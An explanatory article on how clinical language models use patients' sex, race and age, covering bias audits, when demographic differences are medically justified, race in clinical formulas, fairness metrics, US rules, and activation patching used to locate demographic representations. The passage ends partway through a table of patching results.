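# Steering demographic representations in clinical language models when demographics are medically relevant

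## How clinical language models use a patient's sex, race and age

Clinical language models are large language models that hospitals, companies and researchers use to summarise hospital stays, extract facts from medical records, suggest diagnoses or recommend treatments. The text they are given usually includes the patient's sex and age, and often race, and any of these can change what the model writes. Some of these changes are medically justified. For example, a man who has trouble urinating may have prostate cancer, and a pregnant woman with high blood pressure may have pre-eclampsia. In other cases, two patients with identical findings get different answers for no medical reason. Researchers can now find the numbers inside a model that represent these attributes and change them while the model runs, hoping to remove the unjustified differences, but the same edit can also remove the justified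 ones.

### From a clinical note to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

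Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between tokens, so that the activation at "chest pain" can come to depend on "58-year-old woman" a few lines earlier. Its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on one token at a time, and researchers think that this is where the model adds many of the associations it stored in training, such as which patients tend to get which disease. Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which the next layer reads:

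$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what that layer's attention and MLP add to it. Because these additions accumulate, information about a patient's sex that enters early stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If the question is whether this patient needs a CT scan, only "Yes" and "No" matter much, and researchers often track the gap between their logits, the logit difference:

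$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}}$$

When the logit difference is zero, the two answers are equally likely. At 2, "Yes" has about 88% of their combined probability, and at 1 it has about 73%. So if swapping "man" for "woman" moves the logit difference from 2 to 1, "Yes" is still the more likely answer, but the patient's sex has had an effect that someone who read only the final answers could miss.

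### Changing an activation during a run

The model recomputes these numbers each time it runs, so a researcher who has it on their own machine can stop at some layer, change an activation and let the remaining layers continue from the changed value, which is called steering. One way to do this, called activation patching, is to copy an activation from one run into another. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) copied the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a model that was processing a request for a made-up multiple sclerosis case. When they scaled the activation up enough, every patient the model generated was male.

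Prompting changes the input text instead. A user can write "ignore the patient's race", but how the model responds to that instruction depends on its training. Retraining changes the weights, the numbers the model uses in every calculation, so it can affect every later answer. Steering doesn't change the weights, and the model behaves as before once the researcher stops steering. Ahsan and colleagues also see steering as a way to study bias that a direct question might not expose, since a model can respond carefully to an explicit mention of race and still have associations that appear in other contexts.

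Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, which OpenAI does not give GPT-4's users. Ahsan and colleagues therefore worked with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, after checking that it showed a similar skew. Across the field, much of the evidence of bias comes from commercial systems, while the editing experiments use open ones.

### Exaggerated patterns and unwarranted reactions

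In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 exaggerated some real demographic differences in disease. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it still illustrates the problem well. They asked the model to invent patients with each of 18 conditions, using ten prompts a hundred times each. Of the 935 rheumatoid arthritis cases that specified a gender, 911 (97%) were women. The true share is about 66%, a figure Ahsan and colleagues take from a 1980 study by Linos and colleagues. Women made up 96% of the multiple sclerosis cases, compared with roughly 76% in US studies. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, 81% of the invented patients were Black women.

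In all of these cases the association is real and the model exaggerates it. A generator that ignored sex and made half its arthritis patients men would still miss the true share by 16 percentage points, though GPT-4 misses it by 31. Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Zack and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in each group changed little, while telling it to avoid bias made it produce too many women and too many Black patients for every disease.

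GPT-4's answers also changed with attributes that should have made no difference. Zack and colleagues took 19 teaching cases, chosen so that the likely diagnoses should be the same for everyone, and changed only the patient's gender or race. (Two versions of a case that differ only in such an attribute are called a counterfactual pair, and nearly every study in this area uses them.) The rank that GPT-4 gave to the correct top diagnosis shifted significantly in seven of the 19 cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat, and the correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 put it first for every White patient but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men, and it tended to put gonorrhoea of the throat first for the rest. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of runs for a man and 58% for a woman with the same presentation.

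Differences in specialist referrals were not significant, and neither race nor gender had a significant effect on 17 of 22 questions about how the model perceived patients. Correcting the two faults means reducing exaggerated associations to their true size and removing unwarranted reactions entirely, so someone first has to decide which differences are medically justified.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

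Most studies published before mid-2024 agreed with Zack and colleagues. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 reported bias, though they warn that studies with null results are less likely to be published. Age received much less attention than gender or race. In one of the reviewed studies, Andreadis and colleagues found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnoses, but the model recommended urgent care more often to older people. It is unclear whether this is bias, because the same complaint is often riskier in an older patient.

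The 2026 audits seem to disagree. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. They wrote 50 cases in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis and gave them to four models that were already old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they asked for the five most likely diagnoses, the lists for male and female patients differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model.

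That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single changed diagnosis out of five counts as a mismatch, and the average overlap was about what one changed diagnosis would give, or somewhat better. More importantly, the researchers compared male lists with female lists but never with a second set of male lists, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is ordinary randomness. Some of it probably is, since the overlap for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.50 (1 would mean identical sets of diagnoses) as they increased the model's randomness setting.

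Their other experiment gives stronger evidence that the models associate medical specialties with a patient's sex. When asked to guess the sex of a patient whose case gave no clue, all four models answered "female" for every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case and "male" for every cardiology and urology case. When given the option to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, while DeepSeek's model did so 58% of the time. How much these associations affect the output therefore depends a lot on which answers the prompt allows.

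In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with images. They showed 705 dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same short patient history each time, and changed only the demographic labels. Ten versions combined one of five racial or ethnic groups with one of two sexes, another marked these fields "Not stated", and the last left them out. The models produced 25,380 sets of recommendations in total.

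The labels shifted all three models' ratings slightly, but in different ways. On a five-point scale of treatment invasiveness, GPT-5.4 scored Hispanic patients 0.052 points higher than White patients, and Gemini scored Black patients 0.026 points higher. Claude rated Black patients' prognoses 0.055 points worse than White patients' and Asian patients' prognoses 0.029 points better. A shift of 0.055 equals moving about 55 in every 1,000 patients one step down the scale. No dentist would notice this in a single case, but it could add up across a health system. Claude gave women slightly better prognoses than men, Gemini gave them slightly worse ones, and GPT-5.4 showed no sex effect on any outcome. There was no significant evidence that the effect of race depended on sex.

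Saravi and colleagues call this sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias, because they had no correct treatment to compare against. That seems right, particularly since the models' diagnoses from the X-rays differed so much. With no demographics stated, Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82% of the images, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 each found impacted teeth in more than 83%. The recommendation a patient received depended far more on which model was used than on any demographic label.

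The most carefully controlled of these audits found the least bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026. They used six pain cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. They presented each case with eight patient identities (four races, two sexes), either stated or suggested by a name, and compared the answers for each identity with those for a White man on the same case. They also measured how often a model's answer changed when the same prompt was repeated, a baseline that the sex-bias study lacked.

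Across 58,080 responses, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the same question. Six differences were significant under a looser correction within single models, and all six favoured Black patients. They included the largest gap in opioid offers, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

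The null result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioids. On the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote themselves, they could not rule out opioid differences of around 20 percentage points. Their models also gave short answers in a fixed format, which may leave little room for bias to show. Bias looks worse in emergency triage, where the same two researchers had earlier found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model.

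Results have improved since GPT-4, at least for short, tidy cases with a plain demographic label. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from better-controlled studies, because both changed at once.

### Race in notes that never state it

Deleting the patient's race before the model reads the note doesn't work well as a fix, because the model can still infer race from the rest of the note.

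In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit racial terms from nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and White patients at two large hospitals, then trained classifiers to predict each patient's self-reported race. Given notes for one Black and one White patient, the best classifier would correctly identify which was which 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other. A group of 42 physicians could not reliably predict race from the redacted notes.

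Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia and diabetes, which are more common in Black patients. Others reflected the care or the person writing more than the patient's health. Mentions of bruising and redness predicted that a patient was White, though nurses should record both for everyone. Notes also described Black patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding" more often. In a simulation, models that Adam and colleagues trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions.

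The same information can be found in a general language model, not only in small, purpose-built classifiers like those above. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B hospital notes without the recorded race field, though the narrative could still contain racial cues. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict race from the model's activations. With five recorded groups in equal numbers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. A probe on the final token's activation was right about 23% of the time, and one on the average over all tokens about 32%.

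Neither figure is high, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The information about race was still hard to remove. Telling the model to be demographically neutral left the final-token probe above chance and, oddly, put words like "race" into 46% of the summaries. Liu and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to hide race at the final token. The final-token probe fell to 20.3%, close to chance, while the probe on the average stayed near 32%. They suggest that the average collects faint cues from many parts of the note. If so, an edit at a single token will leave most of those cues in place.

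## Deciding whether a demographic attribute should change the answer

Before researchers edit a model to make it fairer, they need to decide whether a patient's demographics should change its answers. That is easy for pain ratings, because a patient's race shouldn't change how much pain a doctor believes they are in. It is harder for a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, because many diseases are more common in one sex or at certain ages. Some clinical formulas use race, and doctors disagree about whether they should.

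### Justified and unjustified differences

Take a counterfactual pair in which $x_A$ describes a woman and $x_B$ describes a man with exactly the same findings. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output as a number, such as the probability it gives to "Yes, order the scan". The model's actual difference is

$$D = f(x_A) - f(x_B)$$

The justified difference, $D^*$, is the gap that medical evidence supports for the same two patients and the same task. The unjustified difference is whatever remains:

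$$U = D - D^*$$

The goal is $D = D^*$. If medicine supports no difference, $D^*$ is zero and both patients should get the same answer. A model is wrong to give them the same answer when medicine does support a difference.

Suppose the evidence supports a gap of 10 percentage points and the model's gap, $D$, is 15, so 5 points are unjustified. If a researcher erases the patient's sex and $D$ falls to zero, the model is off by 10 points in the other direction, twice the original error. In general, erasing an attribute brings the model closer to the target only if the model's gap was more than twice the justified one or pointed the wrong way. GPT-4's invented rheumatoid arthritis patients were that far off, but with a milder exaggeration, erasure would increase the error.

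A model can get the difference between two patients' risks right and still get both risks wrong. If the true risks are 9% and 36%, a model that answers 59% and 86% has the right gap but overestimates both by 50 points, so researchers have to check accuracy separately. They also have to compare $D$ with $D^*$ case by case, because a model that overestimates women's risk by 10 points in half the cases and underestimates it by 10 points in the other half has an average error of zero.

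For most cases, researchers have to estimate $D^*$ from guidelines, studies of how common a disease is, or clinicians' judgement. These sources can contain the same bias that the edit is meant to remove. For example, if doctors test women for heart disease less often than they should, medical records will understate how many women have it. It therefore makes sense to treat $D^*$ as a range and to correct a model only when its gap falls clearly outside that range.

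### Reasons an attribute can matter

Sex matters most when it indicates which organs a patient has. Ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary that causes sudden abdominal pain, is a possible diagnosis for a woman but not for a man. Even so, "woman" is only a stand-in for having ovaries. If the note records that both ovaries were removed, the model should rule out torsion. Similarly, a transgender man may still need cervical screening. Pregnancy also changes which treatments are safe. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can harm a fetus, so a model shouldn't recommend them to a pregnant woman just because it would recommend them to a man with the same blood pressure.

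Some test results also mean different things in men and women. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as a haemoglobin level below 13 grams per decilitre in men and below 12 in women who aren't pregnant, so a level of 12.5 counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman.

More often, sex or age only changes how likely a disease is. Chest pain is more likely to mean a heart attack at 75 than at 25, but some 25-year-olds have heart attacks. The answer should then change only by degree, so a model can easily learn a real pattern and exaggerate it.

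Race is harder to deal with because it can stand in for several things, including ancestry and environmental exposure. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, and a gene variant that makes the epilepsy drug carbamazepine dangerous is more common in people from parts of Asia. As for exposure, Black Americans are more likely to live with polluted air. A direct test for the disease or variant, or a question about where the patient lives, would give better information than race.

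Race can also be a proxy for unequal care, in which case copying the pattern in the data repeats the inequality. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future healthcare costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as needing less help. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so swapping a race label would have given $D = 0$ and missed the problem.

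Occasionally, a model has to take race into account to avoid harming a group. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, can read too high in people with darker skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) looked at patients whose oximeter showed a reasonably safe 92% to 96%. A blood test found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients. A model that treated the same reading identically in both groups would miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. However, skin colour affects the device, and race is only a rough guide to skin colour.

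### The same attribute in two tasks

Whether an attribute matters also depends on how much the model already knows about the patient. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before the finding} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more common it is in people with a disease than in people without it. Suppose 2% of women and 10% of men with a certain complaint have the disease. A woman and a man with this complaint both have a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5, which is useful but far from conclusive. The woman's odds of having the disease rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. The man's rise from 10:90 to 50:90, or about 36%, so a doctor might reasonably scan him first.

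Now suppose the chart contains a specialist's confirmed diagnosis, with a likelihood ratio of 5,000. The woman's probability is about 99.0% and the man's about 99.8%. With evidence this strong, it hardly matters how common the disease was to begin with. If the question is only whether the chart documents the disease, $D^*$ is exactly zero, because the answer depends only on the chart's contents.

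Researchers who measure bias with logit differences should also look at probabilities, because the same gap in logits can reflect important medical knowledge in one task and make no practical difference in another. Bayes' rule multiplies both patients' odds by the same number, which adds the same amount to both of their log-odds, so the gap between them stays at 1.69 however strong the evidence is. With strong evidence, though, the gap in probability shrinks from about 26 percentage points to less than 1.

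The calculation assumes that the finding is equally informative in both sexes, which isn't always true. It also covers only the probability of disease. Even if a chart leaves no doubt that a patient has epilepsy, the patient's sex still matters when a doctor chooses a drug, because valproate can cause serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. An edit that removes sex could therefore be harmless when the model extracts the diagnosis but dangerous when it suggests a treatment.

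### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Computer scientists often define fairness over whole groups instead of matched pairs. Demographic parity requires a model to give a positive answer equally often in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $A$ is the attribute. Parity can make sense when two groups have the same needs, but in diagnosis they often don't. For the disease in the last example, a perfect model tested on 1,000 women and 1,000 men would diagnose 20 women and 100 men, which violates parity. To satisfy parity by diagnosing 60 people in each group, it would have to diagnose 40 healthy women and miss the disease in 40 sick men.

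Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, avoids that problem by comparing people whose true condition is the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

Here $Y$ is the true condition. Sick women and sick men must have the same chance of a positive answer, and so must healthy women and healthy men; a perfect model meets both requirements.

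An imperfect model can fail equalized odds even when it treats each patient according to their risk. Suppose half of sick patients and a tenth of healthy ones have the finding with a likelihood ratio of 5, and a hospital scans anyone whose risk is above 20%. Men with the finding have a 36% risk and get a scan. Women with the finding have a 9% risk and don't. Half of the sick men get a scan and none of the sick women do, even though all the model's probabilities are correct.

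The sick women have a legitimate complaint. Scanning every woman with the finding would catch 10 of the 20 who are sick, but it would also mean scanning 98 healthy women. If the scan is cheap and safe, the hospital should probably do it. It can do so by lowering its threshold for scanning, so that the doctor still sees an accurate estimate of each patient's risk. Telling the doctor that the women's risk is 36% would hide the tradeoff. Better tests would also help, because much of the conflict comes from weak evidence about the individual patient.

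The target $D = D^*$ is closer to a third criterion, calibration within groups, which requires that among the women given a 9% risk, 9% have the disease, and likewise for men. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score generally can't be calibrated within groups and also have balanced errors across them when the disease is more common in one group, the main exception being perfect prediction.

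Comparing groups is still a useful check, because a model can give the same answer when the label is swapped and yet serve one group worse, as the cost algorithm did.

### The dispute over race in clinical formulas

Doctors used formulas that adjust for race long before language models existed, and many institutions have recently removed the adjustment. The results show that the effects of removing an attribute depend heavily on how it is removed.

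Laboratories estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard 2009 equation in the US multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. With the same blood test result, a White patient could have an estimate of 18 and qualify, while a Black patient would have an estimate of 20.9 and not yet qualify.

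Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) developed a replacement for the 2009 equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. Compared with direct measurements, the 2009 equation's estimates were too high by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else. Dropping the race multiplier made the estimates for Black participants 7.1 too low. Refitting the whole equation without race gave a better result, with estimates 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for everyone else.

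The typical error for Black patients therefore stayed about the same size but changed direction, and the estimates for everyone else got worse. Black patients with kidney disease get earlier referrals and transplants. But some Black patients lose access to drugs such as the diabetes drug metformin, which doctors shouldn't prescribe when the estimate is below 30, and some can no longer donate a kidney. Other patients may get a later diagnosis. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the gap between groups, which seems better than either side's preferred version of the creatinine formula.

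The 2021 CKD-EPI equation estimates kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, but not race. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, it gives a filtration rate of about 86 mL/min/1.73 m² for a man and 64 for a woman, mainly because men tend to have more muscle and so produce more creatinine. A language model that follows current US practice should therefore give different estimates for men and women, but the same estimate regardless of race.

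To assess lung function, doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations lowered the expected volume for Black patients, often by 10% to 15%. If the expected volume is 4.0 litres, a patient who breathes out 3.2 litres is at 80% of normal. If the doctor lowers the expected volume by 15%, the same patient is at 94% and may look healthy. Critics argue that the lower average among Black patients partly reflects poverty and pollution, so the adjustment treats avoidable damage as normal.

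Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, found that equations with and without race predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well. But switching to the race-neutral equations would change who counts as ill. The number of Black people classified with one type of breathing impairment would rise by 141%, while the number of White people would fall by 69%. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The change doesn't help every Black patient, because a worse lung result can disqualify someone from a job such as firefighting or make surgeons less willing to operate.

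The 2013 US equations for predicting heart attacks and strokes had separate versions for Black and White patients. For a 55-year-old man with average cholesterol and a blood pressure of 120 who doesn't smoke, the ten-year risk was 6.1% if he was Black and 5.3% if he was White. For a woman with the same results, it was 3.0% if she was Black and 2.1% if she was White. Here the race adjustment made Black patients more likely to qualify for treatment, so removing it could deprive them of preventive drugs.

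The American Heart Association released a replacement without race, called PREVENT, in 2023. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) estimated that 14.3 million fewer adults would receive or qualify for statins if doctors kept the existing treatment thresholds. Over ten years, the reduced use of statins and blood pressure drugs could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes. The change would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults. Most of these effects probably aren't due to removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and generally predicts lower risks. Doctors can also change the thresholds, and patients who don't take unnecessary drugs avoid their side effects.

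People who want to keep race in these formulas argue that leaving out a useful predictor makes the estimates less accurate, sometimes for the patients the change is supposed to help. Opponents reply that race is a crude social category, that people in the same racial group differ greatly, and that building race into medicine encourages doctors to see it as a biological cause. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice matters less in practice than either side implies. It found that even when ignoring race makes risk estimates noticeably worse, few patients' treatment changes, and those patients tend to be close to the threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good.

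The case for removing race seems strongest for kidney function, where a better measurement is available. It is weaker when race predicts something that nothing else in the chart does. Deleting the race term from the old kidney equation without adjusting anything else gave the worst result for Black patients, and deleting race from a language model in the same way could cause a similar error.

Language models can also repeat formulas that medicine has abandoned. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial chatbots on nine questions about race and medicine, and all four gave some answers that relied on discredited racial differences. Those chatbots are now very old, but the problem can return whenever guidelines change after a model is trained.

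### Models that ignore real differences

Most tests of bias in language models don't distinguish justified from unjustified differences in how a model treats groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating every group identically. They argue that a fair model also needs difference awareness, the ability to recognise when groups should get different answers.

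They divide benchmarks into three types. Descriptive benchmarks ask about facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country. Normative benchmarks ask what should happen, so the answer depends on values the researchers need to state. Correlation benchmarks look for associations without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. Asking GPT-4 to invent a patient with arthritis is a correlation task, and it tests accuracy only because researchers compared the results with real prevalence.

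Clinical recommendations often mix facts and values. How likely a woman is to have a disease is a factual question, but how high her risk should be before she gets a scan is partly a value judgment. If a panel of doctors disagrees about $D^*$, it helps to know which of these they disagree about, because more data can settle only the factual question.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in total. Four are descriptive and four are normative. In each benchmark, half of the questions call for different treatment and half call for equal treatment. They score models in two ways:

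$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D'+E'}$$

The first score, DiffAware, covers the questions where groups differ. $A$ counts the answers where the model picks the correct group, $B$ those where it picks the wrong group, and $C$ those where it reports no difference. The second score, CtxtAware, measures whether the model differentiates only when it should, so it also counts $D'$ and $E'$, the answers where the model picks one group or the other when both should be treated the same. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a difference, scores a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

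The study tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. This suggests that general progress in AI might not have solved the problem by itself, although the models are now two years old.

Wang and colleagues also tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models, including one stating that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. The prompts made DiffAware worse in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about asylum, possibly because the prompts made models more likely to choose one group for asylum instead of denying it to both.

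Prompts that encouraged difference awareness had the opposite problem: they improved DiffAware but made models differentiate between groups where there was no difference. A single instruction seems to make a model differentiate more or less overall, without helping it decide when to do so. A later two-stage prompting method is meant to address this.

None of the eight benchmarks covers medical reasons for treating groups differently, so these results are only indirect evidence about clinical models. The multiple-choice format tests whether a model picks the right group, but not whether it gets the size of the difference right. A model that estimates that 97% of arthritis patients are women would correctly answer a question about which sex gets arthritis more often. Medical benchmarks that separate sex-neutral from sex-specific cases fill part of this gap.

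### What US rules require

American hospitals and insurers that use these models are also subject to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include anything an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that scheduling and automated medical coding fall outside it. The same language model could therefore be covered when it suggests a diagnosis but exempt when it assigns a billing code.

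The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the duties in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The ban on discriminating through these tools took effect in July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected attribute as an input, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. These duties apply to the hospital or insurer that uses the tool, whether or not it built it.

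One test that the HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests is to check whether a tool's output varies with race or sex, which amounts to measuring $D$, but the rule doesn't require $D$ to be zero. The letter describes race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need less correction. In its main example, the old kidney equation, hospitals can switch to the version without race, or keep the old one and make sure it doesn't cause Black patients to miss out on referrals and transplants. For pulse oximeters, the letter recommends training staff to check patients of colour for other signs of breathing trouble, so it accepts that equal treatment sometimes requires different precautions.

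A hospital's obligations are less clear when it deletes race from a note and the model infers race from the remaining text. Race may then no longer count as an input the hospital has to look for, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

These requirements remain in force, even though in October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) doesn't list the provision on decision support tools among those affected, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

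In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, a separate civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. HHS will still use statistical disparities as evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, says in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* that the change is limited to Title VI, so it doesn't repeal the duties under Section 1557.

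How strictly HHS will enforce those duties is uncertain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology described the department's intentions as less clear. Hospitals rarely intend a language model to be biased, so enforcement depends largely on how HHS treats unintended differences under Section 1557.

### Targets for common tasks

The right target depends on the task and the attribute. These examples follow current US practice for the kidney formula and assume the two patients are otherwise identical.

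| Task | Attribute | Target for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Find a documented diagnosis in a chart | Sex, race or age | Zero |
| Rate a patient's pain | Sex or race | Zero |
| Rank possible diagnoses | Sex or age | The gap that anatomy and prevalence support, given the findings |
| Decide whether a haemoglobin level of 12.5 means anaemia | Sex | Yes for a man, no for a woman who isn't pregnant |
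| Estimate kidney function from creatinine | Sex or age | The gap in the 2021 equation |
| Estimate kidney function from creatinine | Race | Zero |
| Choose an epilepsy drug | Sex | Extra caution with valproate if the patient could become pregnant |
| Interpret a pulse oximeter reading | Race, as a rough guide to skin colour | Extra checks for patients with darker skin |

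## Finding where sex and race are represented

Once researchers have decided how much a model's answers should differ between two patients, they need to find the activations that produce the difference it actually shows. There are many to search. A model with 32 layers computes 1,280 activations for a 40-token request, and a hospital note can be thousands of tokens long.

Researchers mostly look for representations of sex and race by patching a model's activations or training probes on them. Probing takes less compute because a single run gives the activations for every token and layer, but only patching tests whether the model uses the information.

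### Patching "Male" into a request for a patient

Ahsan and colleagues began with the exaggerated patterns in OLMo-7B-Instruct. Of the patients it made up, 94% of those with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis were women. (They write "gender" instead of "sex" because it is unclear which of the two a language model means by "male" and "female".) They looked for the responsible activations in four steps:

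1. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the output of each MLP layer for the token "Male".
2. They ran it on a request for a patient with a particular disease and, for one token at one layer, replaced the MLP output with the saved one from the same layer.
3. They let the run continue and recorded the probability of "Male" as the patient's gender. The request told the model to start with "Gender:", so that this would be the next word.
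4. They repeated this across tokens and layers.

To compare the patches, they used the rewrite score, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had used to measure how well an edit changes a fact stored in a model:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

$p$ is the probability before the patch, and $p_*$ is the probability after it. The score is the fraction of the possible increase that the patch achieves. If a patch raises the probability of "Male" from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.47 / 0.94, or 0.5. A score of 1 means "Male" became certain, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative score means "Male" became less likely.

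Ahsan and colleagues averaged the scores over six diseases, including asthma and high blood pressure, for which OLMo generated too many female patients. The highest scores were at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. This location is plausible because the model hasn't processed the whole name until it reaches that token.

They then generated 1,000 patients per disease with the patch in place. At normal strength the patch had little effect in OLMo, but at double strength every patient was male. The text remained fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it) below 4, compared with 15.5 for text from a deliberately faulty patch. In one example, a 42-year-old Ms. Sarah Johnson with multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes became a 45-year-old Mr. John Smith with the same three conditions.

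The published version of the study also covers three other models:

| Model | Layer patched | Disease | Male before | Male after patch | Male after stronger patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Multiple sclerosis | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Multiple sclerosis | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | Sarcoidosis | 7% | 92% | 92% |
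| OLMo-2-32B | 39 | Multiple sclerosis | 10% | 96% | 96% |

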